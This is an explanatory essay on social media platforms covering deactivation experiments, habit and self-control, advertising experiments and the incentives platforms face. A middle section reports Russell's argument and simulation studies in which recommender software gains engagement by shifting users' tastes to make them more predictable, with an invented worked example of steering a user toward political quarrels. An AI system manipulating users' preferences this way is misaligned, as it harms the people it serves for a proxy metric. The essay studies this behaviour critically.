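To look for such a trap, Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users about deactivating their accounts for four weeks under three conditions: alone, while other participants at their university were also offered money to leave, and as part of a shutdown covering every participant. For the shutdown, students could either ask for money or give some up to make it happen.

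An earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), explains how real stakes encouraged honest answers. A computer drew a payment at random. If a student selected for the study had said she would leave for less than that amount, she would be paid the computer's amount to leave. If she had asked for more, she would keep her account and get nothing. Her best plan was to tell the truth. If she needed $50 but said $80, and the computer drew $60, she would miss an offer she would have liked. If she said $30 and the computer drew $40, she would have to leave for too little. The researchers said they would check profiles and ask for screenshots before paying anyone.

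Students' choices about the shutdown were less certain to take effect, because it would go ahead only if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of this at 45 per cent on average, which seems optimistic. But those who thought the shutdown more likely also favoured it more, so doubt about whether it would happen does not explain the result.

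In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) give these averages for four weeks:

| Condition | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| User leaves while others are offered money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Whole campus leaves, users' answers | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Whole campus leaves, non-users' answers included | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

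By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to average users, but they would pay $24 for everyone, themselves included, to lose it. Together, these figures imply that being the only one without TikTok is about $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it.

The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, against 46 per cent of Instagram users, and Instagram's average of $6 is close to zero. However, when the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes and only 33 per cent of TikTok users did. By both measures, many people use a platform they wish would go away, but TikTok looks worse on the first and Instagram on the second.

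To check whether students simply disliked technology companies, or whether the questions had biased them towards a negative answer, the researchers ran the same experiment with phone maps, which people use without much caring whether their friends do. Students put a large positive value on having maps on campus, and only 5 per cent preferred a world without them. A general dislike of phone apps is therefore an unlikely explanation. The result does not rule out a more specific disapproval, since a student might pay to stop classmates wasting their evenings on TikTok without feeling left out herself.

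Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it.

### How far the student results reach

College students are heavy users who live among their friends, so the trap may well be weaker for a 50-year-old who mostly watches cooking videos. Many students also dropped out before naming a price. In the 2023 version, only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a possible deactivation. Some of those who refused mentioned privacy. Others did not want to be without their account while their friends still had theirs, and they may be the most trapped of all. The main Instagram sample also included only 25 non-users, so we learn little about them from that experiment.

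A four-week shutdown on one campus is also different from a world without TikTok. Some students might enjoy a month's break but object to losing the app for good. On the other hand, students estimated that 57 per cent of their mutual friends on Instagram were at college too, so a campus shutdown would remove only part of the pressure.

The $39 figure is harder to explain. Students had been told to expect about 90 per cent of participants to comply. If being off TikTok does no social harm once most classmates have left, the app itself must be worth roughly $39 to the average user, and it is unclear why the same users would pay to shut it down. They may still have worried about missing out, because they had friends elsewhere or expected more classmates to stay than they had been told. Other people's use may also bother those who have joined, for instance when everyone at dinner is looking at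 a phone, in which case joining protects them from only some of the harm.

### Habit and self-control

Even if all their friends left, some people would still find it hard to stop. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) separate this problem into habit, where using an app today makes a person want it more later, and weak self-control, where people use it more than they planned to. Habit alone need not be harmful, since people also form habits of reading or exercising, but together with weak self-control it makes overuse build up over time.

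*Digital addiction* (2026) summarises an experiment that began in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook adverts. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. If habit played no part, we would expect their use to return to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

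To measure self-control, the researchers let other participants set their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. Of these participants, 89 per cent set limits without being paid to, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they always used their phones as planned.

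Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model to estimate that the same people would use the apps 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This is about twice the reduction that the limits produced, so a good part of the estimate depends on the model. The estimate also varies widely between people, with weak self-control adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

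The participants were adults in the first year of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms, so the results may be different now. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. Most phones already have such a tool, but it is often hard to find in the menus, and many limits are easy to override on the spot. If a limit can't be overridden, people who sometimes have a good reason to break it may stop using the tool altogether. The researchers therefore also tested versions that made people wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes for more time, because the temptation might pass while they waited.

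Allcott and colleagues estimate that weak self-control costs the average user $4.62 every three weeks, or about $80 a year. This is small beside the $1,200 a year that Aral and colleagues estimate users gain from Facebook, and Allcott and colleagues accept that people can overuse something and still gain a lot from it. The trap is a bigger problem for the platforms' defenders, because part of the $1,200 may reflect the harm of being left out, which would not exist without Facebook.

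The trap and the habit probably also reinforce each other. If one student can't stop using Instagram, it becomes a little harder for her friends to stay away, and those who join then form habits of their own. The 31 per cent estimate does not include this effect.

### A herd without a fence

A user can delete an account in a few minutes, but may then lose touch with friends who stay, or reinstall the app a week later out of habit. A farmer's fence holds each animal separately, so a cow that finds a gap can leave alone. A closer comparison might be the sheep on some unfenced hills in northern England, which stay on their own part of the hill because they learned to as lambs, alongside their mothers.

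Other products create this kind of pressure too. In a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44 per cent of Americans who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands. But platform companies can add to the pressure. TikTok, for example, does not show video comments to people without accounts, and X does not show them full threads. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, a company can win users by making life worse for people who stay away, without improving the product.

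The fifth part of the livestock claim, that users cannot leave, is therefore false if taken literally. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that many users would be worse off if they left alone and that much of this loss would disappear if their friends left too. This makes the threat of leaving a weak check on the company. In principle, TikTok could make the average student almost $55 a month worse off before she left on her own, even though she would already pay to have it gone from campus.

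The right remedy also depends on why a person stays. Locking the phone helps with habit but doesn't change what classmates are doing. Changing that requires people to act together, as in the American pledge Wait Until 8th, in which parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same school and grade have signed. A law could restrict everyone at once, but that would include the 40 per cent of TikTok users in the experiment who did not want the app gone.

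## Do platforms change their users as breeding changed farm animals?

Critics who say that platforms change their users as farmers changed cattle rarely specify whether they mean teaching, breeding or culling. Farmers have changed their animals in all three ways. A hill sheep learns from its mother where to graze, but its size and fleece depend partly on which rams people chose to keep.

### Breeding, training and retention

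A farmer breeds animals by deciding which of them have young. If a dairy farmer keeps calves only from the best milkers, each generation tends to give a little more milk than the last, and the calves inherit the change without being taught. Training changes an animal only within its own lifetime. A cow can learn to walk to the milking parlour when the gate opens, but her calf will have to learn it too. Retention changes which animals are in the herd, not the animals themselves. A farmer who sells every cow that kicks ends up with a calmer herd.

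Platforms cannot breed their users, because no company chooses who has children. Livestock also grow in number under their keepers, whereas many societies with heavy internet use have too few births to replace their populations. But platforms can train people by rewarding some kinds of behaviour with attention, and they affect who stays, because people who dislike a feed may leave. On a farm, choosing which animals to keep also affects which ones breed, since a slaughtered cow has no more calves, but people who leave a platform can still have children.

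Breeding and training differ in how long their effects last. If breeders stopped selecting cows tomorrow, cows would still give far more milk than their ancestors did. The habits a platform trains into its users may fade when the rewards stop, and new users start without them.

### Russell's claim

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known argument that platforms train people's tastes. In his book *Human Compatible*, he says that software rewarded for clicks can get more of them if it learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it just learns what people like and shows them more of it. He argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the software learns to make users more extreme, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the results.

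A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the system shows them. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that quotes Russell's passage, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would cause such shifts but doubts that today's systems do. It argues that changing people is hard and that the software would gain much more from showing them what they already like. The post also separates new preferences from new information. If YouTube introduces a man to a channel about canal boats and he watches forty episodes, he may have found something he would always have enjoyed, but his clicks would look the same if YouTube had changed his tastes.

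### A worked example

An invented model shows when Russell's strategy would be worthwhile. Suppose a woman's taste in videos is 80 per cent gardening and 20 per cent political quarrels. The chance that she clicks on a gardening video is 0.6 times her taste for gardening, and the chance that she clicks on a quarrel is 0.9 times her taste for quarrels. The second multiplier is higher because the model assumes that people absorbed in a political fight click more reliably than keen gardeners. Each video she sees moves her taste 10 percentage points towards its subject, up to 100 per cent.

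At the start, the user has a 48 per cent chance of clicking on a gardening video and an 18 per cent chance of clicking on a video of a quarrel. A recommender that optimises only for the next click will show her gardening. Her chance of clicking rises to 54 per cent for the second video and stays at 60 per cent from the third. A recommender that also optimises for later clicks can show her quarrels instead. Her chance of clicking is then only 18, 27 and 36 per cent for the first three videos, but it is 90 per cent from the ninth onwards.

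| Policy | Expected clicks, 10 videos | Expected clicks, 20 videos | 20 videos, scored by her starting taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: show what she likes now | 5.82 | 11.82 | 9.6 |
| Taste-changing: show quarrels | 5.76 | 14.76 | 3.6 |

The taste-changing policy gets slightly fewer clicks than the honest policy over ten videos, but clearly more over twenty. When every video is scored by the user's original taste, as in the last column, the honest policy does far better, though a company that counted only clicks would not see this.

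This result depends on two assumptions. If quarrels had the same multiplier as gardening, 0.6, the planner would gain nothing by changing her. And if each video moved her taste by one point instead of ten, the planner would need 94 videos to come out ahead, and would have to detect that slow payoff among all the other reasons people click. The doubt raised in the forum post is mainly about the second assumption. The honest policy also changes her, since she ends up liking only gardening.

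### Simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a more elaborate version in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They simulated a news service whose software tries to predict which article each user will click. The software can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Seeing a type of article makes users more interested in it, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. The software can therefore benefit both from training users' interests and from retaining the users who like what it shows them.

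Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary recommenders with ones they had, in effect, bred. They ran 20 side by side and repeatedly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. This selection improved accuracy, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The individual recommenders were not designed to plan ahead, but selection favoured those whose earlier choices had happened to make their users more predictable. A/B tests that run for weeks could select for the same effect.

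The researchers stress that they built the shifts into the simulation, so it cannot show whether real news readers change this way. Its scoring also gives retention more influence than a platform would. Suppose the software predicts half of its users correctly 80 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent. If the second half leaves, average accuracy rises from 65 to 80 per cent, but an advertising company would lose half its audience.

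Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, tested Russell's claim more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their simulated users gradually adopt tastes that are easier for the feed to satisfy, and some tastes make users' choices more predictable. The researchers scored each recommender by the engagement it got. They also scored the same items by the tastes users had at the start and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

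| Recommender | Engagement | By starting tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted recommender by showing users things their earlier selves would have valued at roughly nothing. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the planner served users' original tastes much better but got about 8 per cent less engagement than the short-sighted recommender.

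Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a planner would gain by manipulating people, and they say not every real setting will be like this. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

It is also hard to say which shifts are bad. A feed that taught someone to love opera would count as a failure in the "starting tastes" column. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can influence what people want. Each one either risks allowing influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical.

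### Recommenders that plan ahead

Platforms have begun to use the kind of planning whose risks these simulations show. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video streaming service. Software that tried to maximise the value of a whole session led people to watch 8.85 per cent more videos than software that chose the best next item. The Chinese video company Kuaishou tried to plan over a longer period by valuing the lasting relationship between a viewer and the people whose videos they watch. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), this raised average watch time by 0.131 per cent, which is less than ten seconds on two hours of viewing, and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent.

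*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest, a site where people collect pictures and ideas. The system rewards Pinterest's software when someone starts using the site for something outside their established interests. For example, a person who came for recipes might start planning a garden. The company is therefore rewarding a change in what people do there, but one that broadens their interests rather than narrowing them as Russell feared.

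None of these results shows a preference shift. Planning could also increase viewing by avoiding repetition or by introducing people to things that already suited their tastes. The companies report engagement and retention, which would rise either way. The results do show that the incentive in Russell's argument now exists in working products. The gains range from substantial to tiny, with the smallest coming from the attempt to plan furthest ahead.

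### What likes teach people

The evidence that platforms train behaviour is better. A rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that delivers food, presses the lever faster when food comes more often. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people likewise post more often when they get more likes. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. When Instagram users had been getting many likes, the gap before their next post was about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter. The pattern was as strong on a gardening forum but weaker on one about men's fashion, where the gap shrank by 8 per cent.

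Someone on holiday might post more often and also get more likes because the pictures are better, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 176 people to post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes, and controlled how many likes each meme got. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when they received 0 to 9 likes than when they received 10 to 19.

Reward only partly explains how people post. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that their model fit the data better when it included habit, the tendency to keep posting at the usual pace whatever the response. Frequent posters were the most habitual, while women and younger people adjusted more to likes. The researchers found no link between wellbeing and either habit or reward learning. Teenagers may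 be easier to train. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, adolescents learned faster from likes than adults did, and felt worse when likes fell.

Likes can also affect what people write. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people (*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, 2021). If someone's outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares one day, that person expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next. The effect was small, and weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so we can't assume it keeps compounding.

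Brady and colleagues then ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a feed, then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged or a neutral political tweet. When outrage earned more likes, they learned to choose it more often. When neutral tweets earned more, participants who had seen a neutral feed learned to choose those. Rewards therefore shape what people learn to post, and platforms influence those rewards by deciding how many people see each post. If a ranking model places posts higher when they get strong reactions, and outrage gets such reactions, the platform will reward outrage even if nobody at the company wants more of it.

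Participants also learned from the feed. Those who had scrolled through mostly outraged tweets were much more likely to choose outrage the first time, before they had received any likes. This is the closest thing to inheritance on a platform, because newcomers can pick up a habit that earlier users learned through rewards.

These studies measured what people wrote, and people may write angrier things than they feel. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, by Brady, Luo and colleagues, found that readers systematically overestimated how outraged Twitter users said they had been when they posted. Even so, *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* found that people reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when using Twitter than they did at other times. It could not show whether Twitter use caused the outrage, since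 people may open Twitter because they are already angry.

### Changing the feed

In the 2020 election project with Meta, people's attitudes mostly didn't change when researchers made the feed chronological, removed reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. This is evidence against the idea that feeds constantly remake people's attitudes.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and installed a browser extension that could rearrange, remove or add posts. For up to six months around the 2024 election, most participants got one of five alternative feeds. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from credible outlets.

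On average, the new feeds reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been widening by 0.6 points a year for decades, so the feeds reversed about two and a half years of widening. But Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. An earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which pushed hostile political posts down the feed on X, had narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points in ten days.

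On this evidence, feeds affect political feelings only slightly, which counts against Russell's more dramatic claims. But the experiments could miss a good deal. The browser extension did not change the feeds on people's phones. Most participants had presumably used these platforms for years, and six months of a different feed may not undo the effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds the problem of spillovers, which also affects experiments on quitting. A participant with a calmer feed still talks to friends, reads journalists and hears politicians who are responding to the ordinary one.

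Political hostility also differs from a preference for one kind of video over another. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on what people choose to read. When a ranking was personalised and also rewarded engagement, audiences became more divided and people consumed more extreme material. A ranking can have these effects by sorting people more efficiently, without changing anyone's views.

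Software may not need to change people to get predictable reactions from them. Stanford University (2026) reports that posts that clash with users' stated values are more likely to appear in X's "For You" feed than posts that match them. Researchers there attribute this to people's tendency to engage with things they disagree with. Someone who habitually corrects strangers about vaccines, for example, already generates many clicks.

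A person's behaviour can change lastingly while the person stays much the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran for the public good. The campaign changed what people clicked on, the recommender learned from those clicks, and people remained more engaged after the campaign ended. Some of what looks like a change in users may therefore be a change in the recommender. That part, unlike a genetic change in a cow, might be reversed by deleting the platform's record of the person's clicks.

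### Are people becoming tame?

Harari wrote that we are creating "tame humans" who, like dairy cows, produce a great deal and have lost some of their ancestors' abilities. The claim about production has some support, since likes make people post sooner and so produce more data. But the changes researchers have found, in how often people post and, slightly, in how angrily they write, are much shallower than the changes breeders made to the traits calves are born with.

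There is less evidence for lost abilities. Harari says that people who rely on Google become worse at finding information for themselves and that navigation skills have declined in a similar way, but he cites no studies for either claim. The best experimental evidence concerns attention, which seems to recover. Castelo and colleagues found that it improved after only two weeks without mobile internet, which suggests that phones were distracting people but had not permanently damaged their ability to concentrate.

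"Tame" also poorly describes what people have learned. Farmers bred cattle to be docile, while the best-documented lesson on Twitter is to express more outrage. People also try to influence what platforms show them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that participants who knew how a music recommender worked changed their behaviour to affect what it would play later. Some wanted to help it learn their tastes, and others wanted to hide things from it. Older participants, who are often assumed to be naive about technology, did this too.

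Harari's fear is more plausible for people who grow up with these platforms. An adult who joined Facebook at 30 had already formed tastes and habits elsewhere, and can go back to some of them. A 12-year-old learns faster from likes, and may only have known groups of friends whose conversation was partly shaped by a feed. We can't learn much about such children by paying adults to change their settings for six months.

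## When does it pay a platform to look after its users?

A company that can hold people's attention and shift some of their habits still has a reason to treat them well if treating them badly costs it money. On McInerney's curve, a farmer has this reason only up to point B, where the animal is best off. Users can leave a platform, so looking after them ought to be more profitable than looking after cows.

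### Placing a platform on the curve

For a platform, yield is what the company earns from its users over several years. The height of the curve is how much better or worse off users are than they would be without the platform. The company controls how much pressure it puts on them, for example through the number of adverts and notifications and how hard it is to stop watching.

Point B is the pressure at which users gain most. It need not be zero, because a platform that never notified anyone would let people miss messages they wanted. At C, so many users leave that the yield collapses too. D is the legal minimum, which governments have mostly set for young people. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) mentions Thailand's 2003 ban on young people playing online games between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and Chinese rules from 2007 that made game developers reduce or stop rewards after a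 certain number of hours of play.

A company could test whether looking after its users pays by easing the pressure on a random group of them, waiting, and then measuring both their wellbeing and how much money they bring in. If users feel better and the company earns more, it had been pressing them so hard that it reduced its own earnings. If they feel better and it earns less, the platform is past B and looking after users costs it money. If both wellbeing and earnings fall, the platform has not yet reached B.

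Companies find wellbeing much harder to track than yield, which they measure constantly. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Most tests are too small to detect such a change. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in wellbeing between those who got the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months.

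### Watching more and gaining less

A company that cannot measure its users' wellbeing may measure their viewing instead. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how this goes wrong. Their user has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective side, which knows what the time is worth. They count only the reflective side's gains as the user's real interest.

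Suppose a man opens a video app. Three numbers describe his visit:

- v is the average value to him of each video he wants to watch. The same time spent on something else would be worth 1.
- q is the chance, after each of these videos, that he still wants another.
- p is the chance that a video hooks his impulsive side, so that he goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

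On average, the visit then comes to:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to him = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos he wants. The second covers the extra videos he watches after he has had enough, each of which gives him nothing and wastes time worth 1 to him. If the net value of an average visit is below zero, he doesn't open the app.

As an invented example, let q be 0.8, so he wants five videos on average. Suppose also that more moreish videos tend to be better, with v = 1.2 + 0.8p.

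| Moreishness (p) | Value of each wanted video (v) | Videos watched | Net value to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 5.3 | 1.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.60 | 6.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.80 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.84 | 9.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.92 | 0 | 0 (a visit would cost him 4.40) |

Viewing and value rise together until moreishness reaches 0.5, which is point B. From 0.5 to 0.8, his viewing rises by half, but his gain falls by nine-tenths. At about 0.81 he gains nothing, and beyond that he stops opening the app, so viewing drops from just over nine videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in an example of this form, the setting that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no gain. A company that maximised viewing would therefore stop at the edge of C.

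The company sees only how many videos he watches. In the row with eight videos, he gained 0.8 from each of the five he wanted and lost 1 on each of the three he watched after that, so the visit was worth 1 to him. If he had wanted all eight, it would have been worth 6.4, and the company's records of his viewing would look the same.

In the model, the company tries to please its users but fails because it assumes that people want whatever they watch. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a similar failure in a field experiment, where a short-video platform tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, apparently because some viewers liked celebrities more than the ranking software had predicted.

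The man in the model knows better than most people what an average visit is worth, and he avoids apps that make him worse off. This protection fails in a product market trap. If staying away would leave him 2 worse off because his friends are all on the app, the company could raise moreishness to 0.87 before he left. He would then watch about 11.5 videos a visit and be 2 worse off than if the app did not exist.

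Without the trap, a company that maximised viewing would leave users with a net gain of about zero. The deactivation experiments found about this for adults, but a service that made little difference to people's lives would produce the same result.

### When a rival makes things worse

Competition could push platforms back towards B, since users can move to whichever one treats them best. Ichihashi and Kim show that whether it does depends on how much attention people have to spare. In their model, making a platform more addictive makes it less worth joining, but increases what a user gets from each extra minute once she has joined. Features that do this might include infinite scroll and loot boxes, which are random prizes in video games. The user first decides which platforms to join, knowing how addictive they are, then divides her time between them.

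A rival has two opposite effects. It gives the user somewhere else to go, so a platform must be less addictive to persuade her to join. But each platform can also take time from the other by becoming more addictive. Ichihashi and Kim illustrate this with a user who gets 1 − e^−(a − d) from a platform when she gives it attention a and its addictiveness is d, and for whom each unit of attention costs 0.5. Solving their example for two levels of available attention gives these results:

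| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.151 |
| 0.6 | Two rivals | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two rivals | 0.163 | 0.072 |

When a user has little attention to give, a single platform already gets all of it, so it gains nothing by becoming more addictive. Adding a second platform gives her more choice but leaves her worse off, because the rivals make themselves more addictive to compete for the same minutes. If one company owned both, it would have no reason to make either addictive. When she has more attention to give, a single platform can keep adding addictive features until she is barely willing to join, and a rival then makes her better off.

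The first result assumes that a company leaves out addictive features when it has nothing to gain from them. Ichihashi and Kim show that this assumption is unnecessary if such features cost money to build. If the features cost enough, the rivals would all earn more by agreeing on a limit, but each would still want the others to stop first. Ichihashi and Kim compare this to a shared pasture that everyone overgrazes. McInerney's farmer has the same problem and cannot stay at B while the neighbours move past it.

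A limit on the user's time can help her even without an agreement between the companies. In the table, cutting her available attention from 1.0 to 0.6 makes two rival platforms less than half as addictive and raises her benefit from 0.072 to 0.112.

Some evidence suggests that real platforms are closer to the case where attention is scarce. People who gave up Instagram in 2020 spent all the time they saved on other apps, as we would expect if platforms mostly take time from one another. But people who gave up Facebook spent only about three-quarters of their saved time on other apps. The model also leaves out friends, who may affect which platforms people join more than addictiveness does.

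### Google and Pandora

Few companies have published experiments long enough to show whether restraint pays. Google studied how people learn to ignore search adverts, an effect its researchers call ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, showed one group of users a changed set of adverts, usually for about three months, while a comparison group saw the normal ones. They then showed both groups the same adverts, so any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

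*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people's willingness to click on adverts depended on the quality of the adverts they had already seen and clicked on, including the quality of the pages they led to. Bad adverts therefore made people less willing to click later, when Google needed them to. Over two years, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half, which the paper says was good for both users and the business. The paper concludes that "more ads equals more money" is misguided in the long run, though short tests might support it.

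*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger and longer test by the internet radio service Pandora. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to one of nine levels of advertising. The lightest group heard 2.7 adverts an hour and the heaviest 5.0. By the final month, each extra advert per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1 per cent. Most of the drop came from people listening on fewer days or giving up Pandora altogether. The effect kept growing for more than a year, and a test lasting a month or two would have shown about a third of it.

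Even the full effect was small. A 1 per cent increase in adverts reduced listening by only 0.07 per cent. The group given the most adverts heard 38 per cent more an hour than people on Pandora's usual schedule and listened 2.9 per cent less, so they heard about a third more adverts in total. Pandora may not have been able to sell all of these at the usual price, and its agreement with Goli and colleagues barred them from publishing a full cost-benefit calculation. They warn that adding adverts for everyone might lose too many listeners to be worthwhile. Still, the listeners' reaction alone gave Pandora little reason to limit adverts.

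The difference may lie in how the companies were paid. Google earns money when people click on search adverts, so it loses income as soon as users ignore the adverts. Pandora sold its adverts in advance and could play one to a listener who ignored it. If this explanation is right, Google's users were protected because their annoyance directly reduced its income, even if they never considered leaving.

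### Notifications, clickbait and badges

Other long tests varied what platforms show people or how often they interrupt them:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only a few, highly relevant notifications | Use falls | Use is higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| YouTube ranks tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time has recovered and risen above the comparison group's after three months |
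| Facebook removes some quality checks from its ranking | Posts seen are up about 0.4% after a month | Activity is lower after two years |
| Pinterest adds badges, small marks that something new is waiting | Daily users are up 7% | Daily users are still up 2.5% in the long run |

In the notification test, Facebook's data scientists suspected that happier users would eventually use the app more. According to their account, reproduced in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), use came back "little by little" as people returned without prompting. A manager who looked only at the first weeks would have cancelled the change.

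The results on clickbait and tabloid videos that Cunningham and colleagues collected also support restraint. When Facebook removed quality checks, dropping those against clickbait and websites full of adverts had the largest effects. People saw more posts at first, then became less active. In all three cases, restraint benefited the platform only later.

Pinterest's badges are a counterexample, since the company still benefited overall even though most of the gain faded. Twitter did not gain by giving up ranking. It had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 study found that they saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed. As with Facebook's chronological feed, lower use does not show that these users were worse off.

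These results come from company blogs, leaked documents and books. Companies are more likely to publicise tests that make treating users well look profitable, and researchers favour surprising results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a short-term gain rarely turns into a long-term loss and that published work exaggerates how often this happens. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months.

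Two months is short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to react. Many tests also involve changes that users like from the start, so we wouldn't expect their effects to reverse. But the experts' experience is still evidence against the hope that pressure on users usually backfires eventually. The exceptions they named included content quality, pricing, and "hyper monetization" in games, where a company presses players for more money until they leave.

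### What profit protects users from

Profit protects users well when they react to bad treatment in a way that costs the company money, and when the company waits long enough to notice. Google seems to have gained from showing fewer adverts, and YouTube from demoting tabloid videos. But many harms do not meet these conditions, so the claim that no firm would harm its own customers is only partly right.

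Looking after users pays only if they are able to leave. Pandora listeners could switch to another music service without losing touch with anyone, yet they responded only weakly to more adverts. Someone whose friends are all on Instagram would lose more by leaving, so Instagram can probably show them more adverts before they leave.

Preventing harm also pays a platform only if the harm reduces use. Annoying adverts do reduce it, though slowly. But in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, videos that people regret watching increase viewing. Similarly, a teenager who feels lonely after an evening on TikTok may open it again for company. A longer experiment would not give the company a reason to prevent these harms, because it would still see more use and earn more from it.

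A later fall in use gives managers little reason to look after users if their work is judged before the fall appears. Sigerson and colleagues found that platforms want good long-term results but typically run tests for between three days and three months, then extrapolate. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies often judge a new feature on one or two weeks of data and a team on six to twelve months. A team that weakened Facebook's quality checks could have met its targets well before the two-year result came in. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, in which the effect of adverts on subscriptions settled in less than six months but the effect on listening took more than a year. Managers could therefore see nearly all the subscriptions they had gained while the loss of listening was still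 growing.

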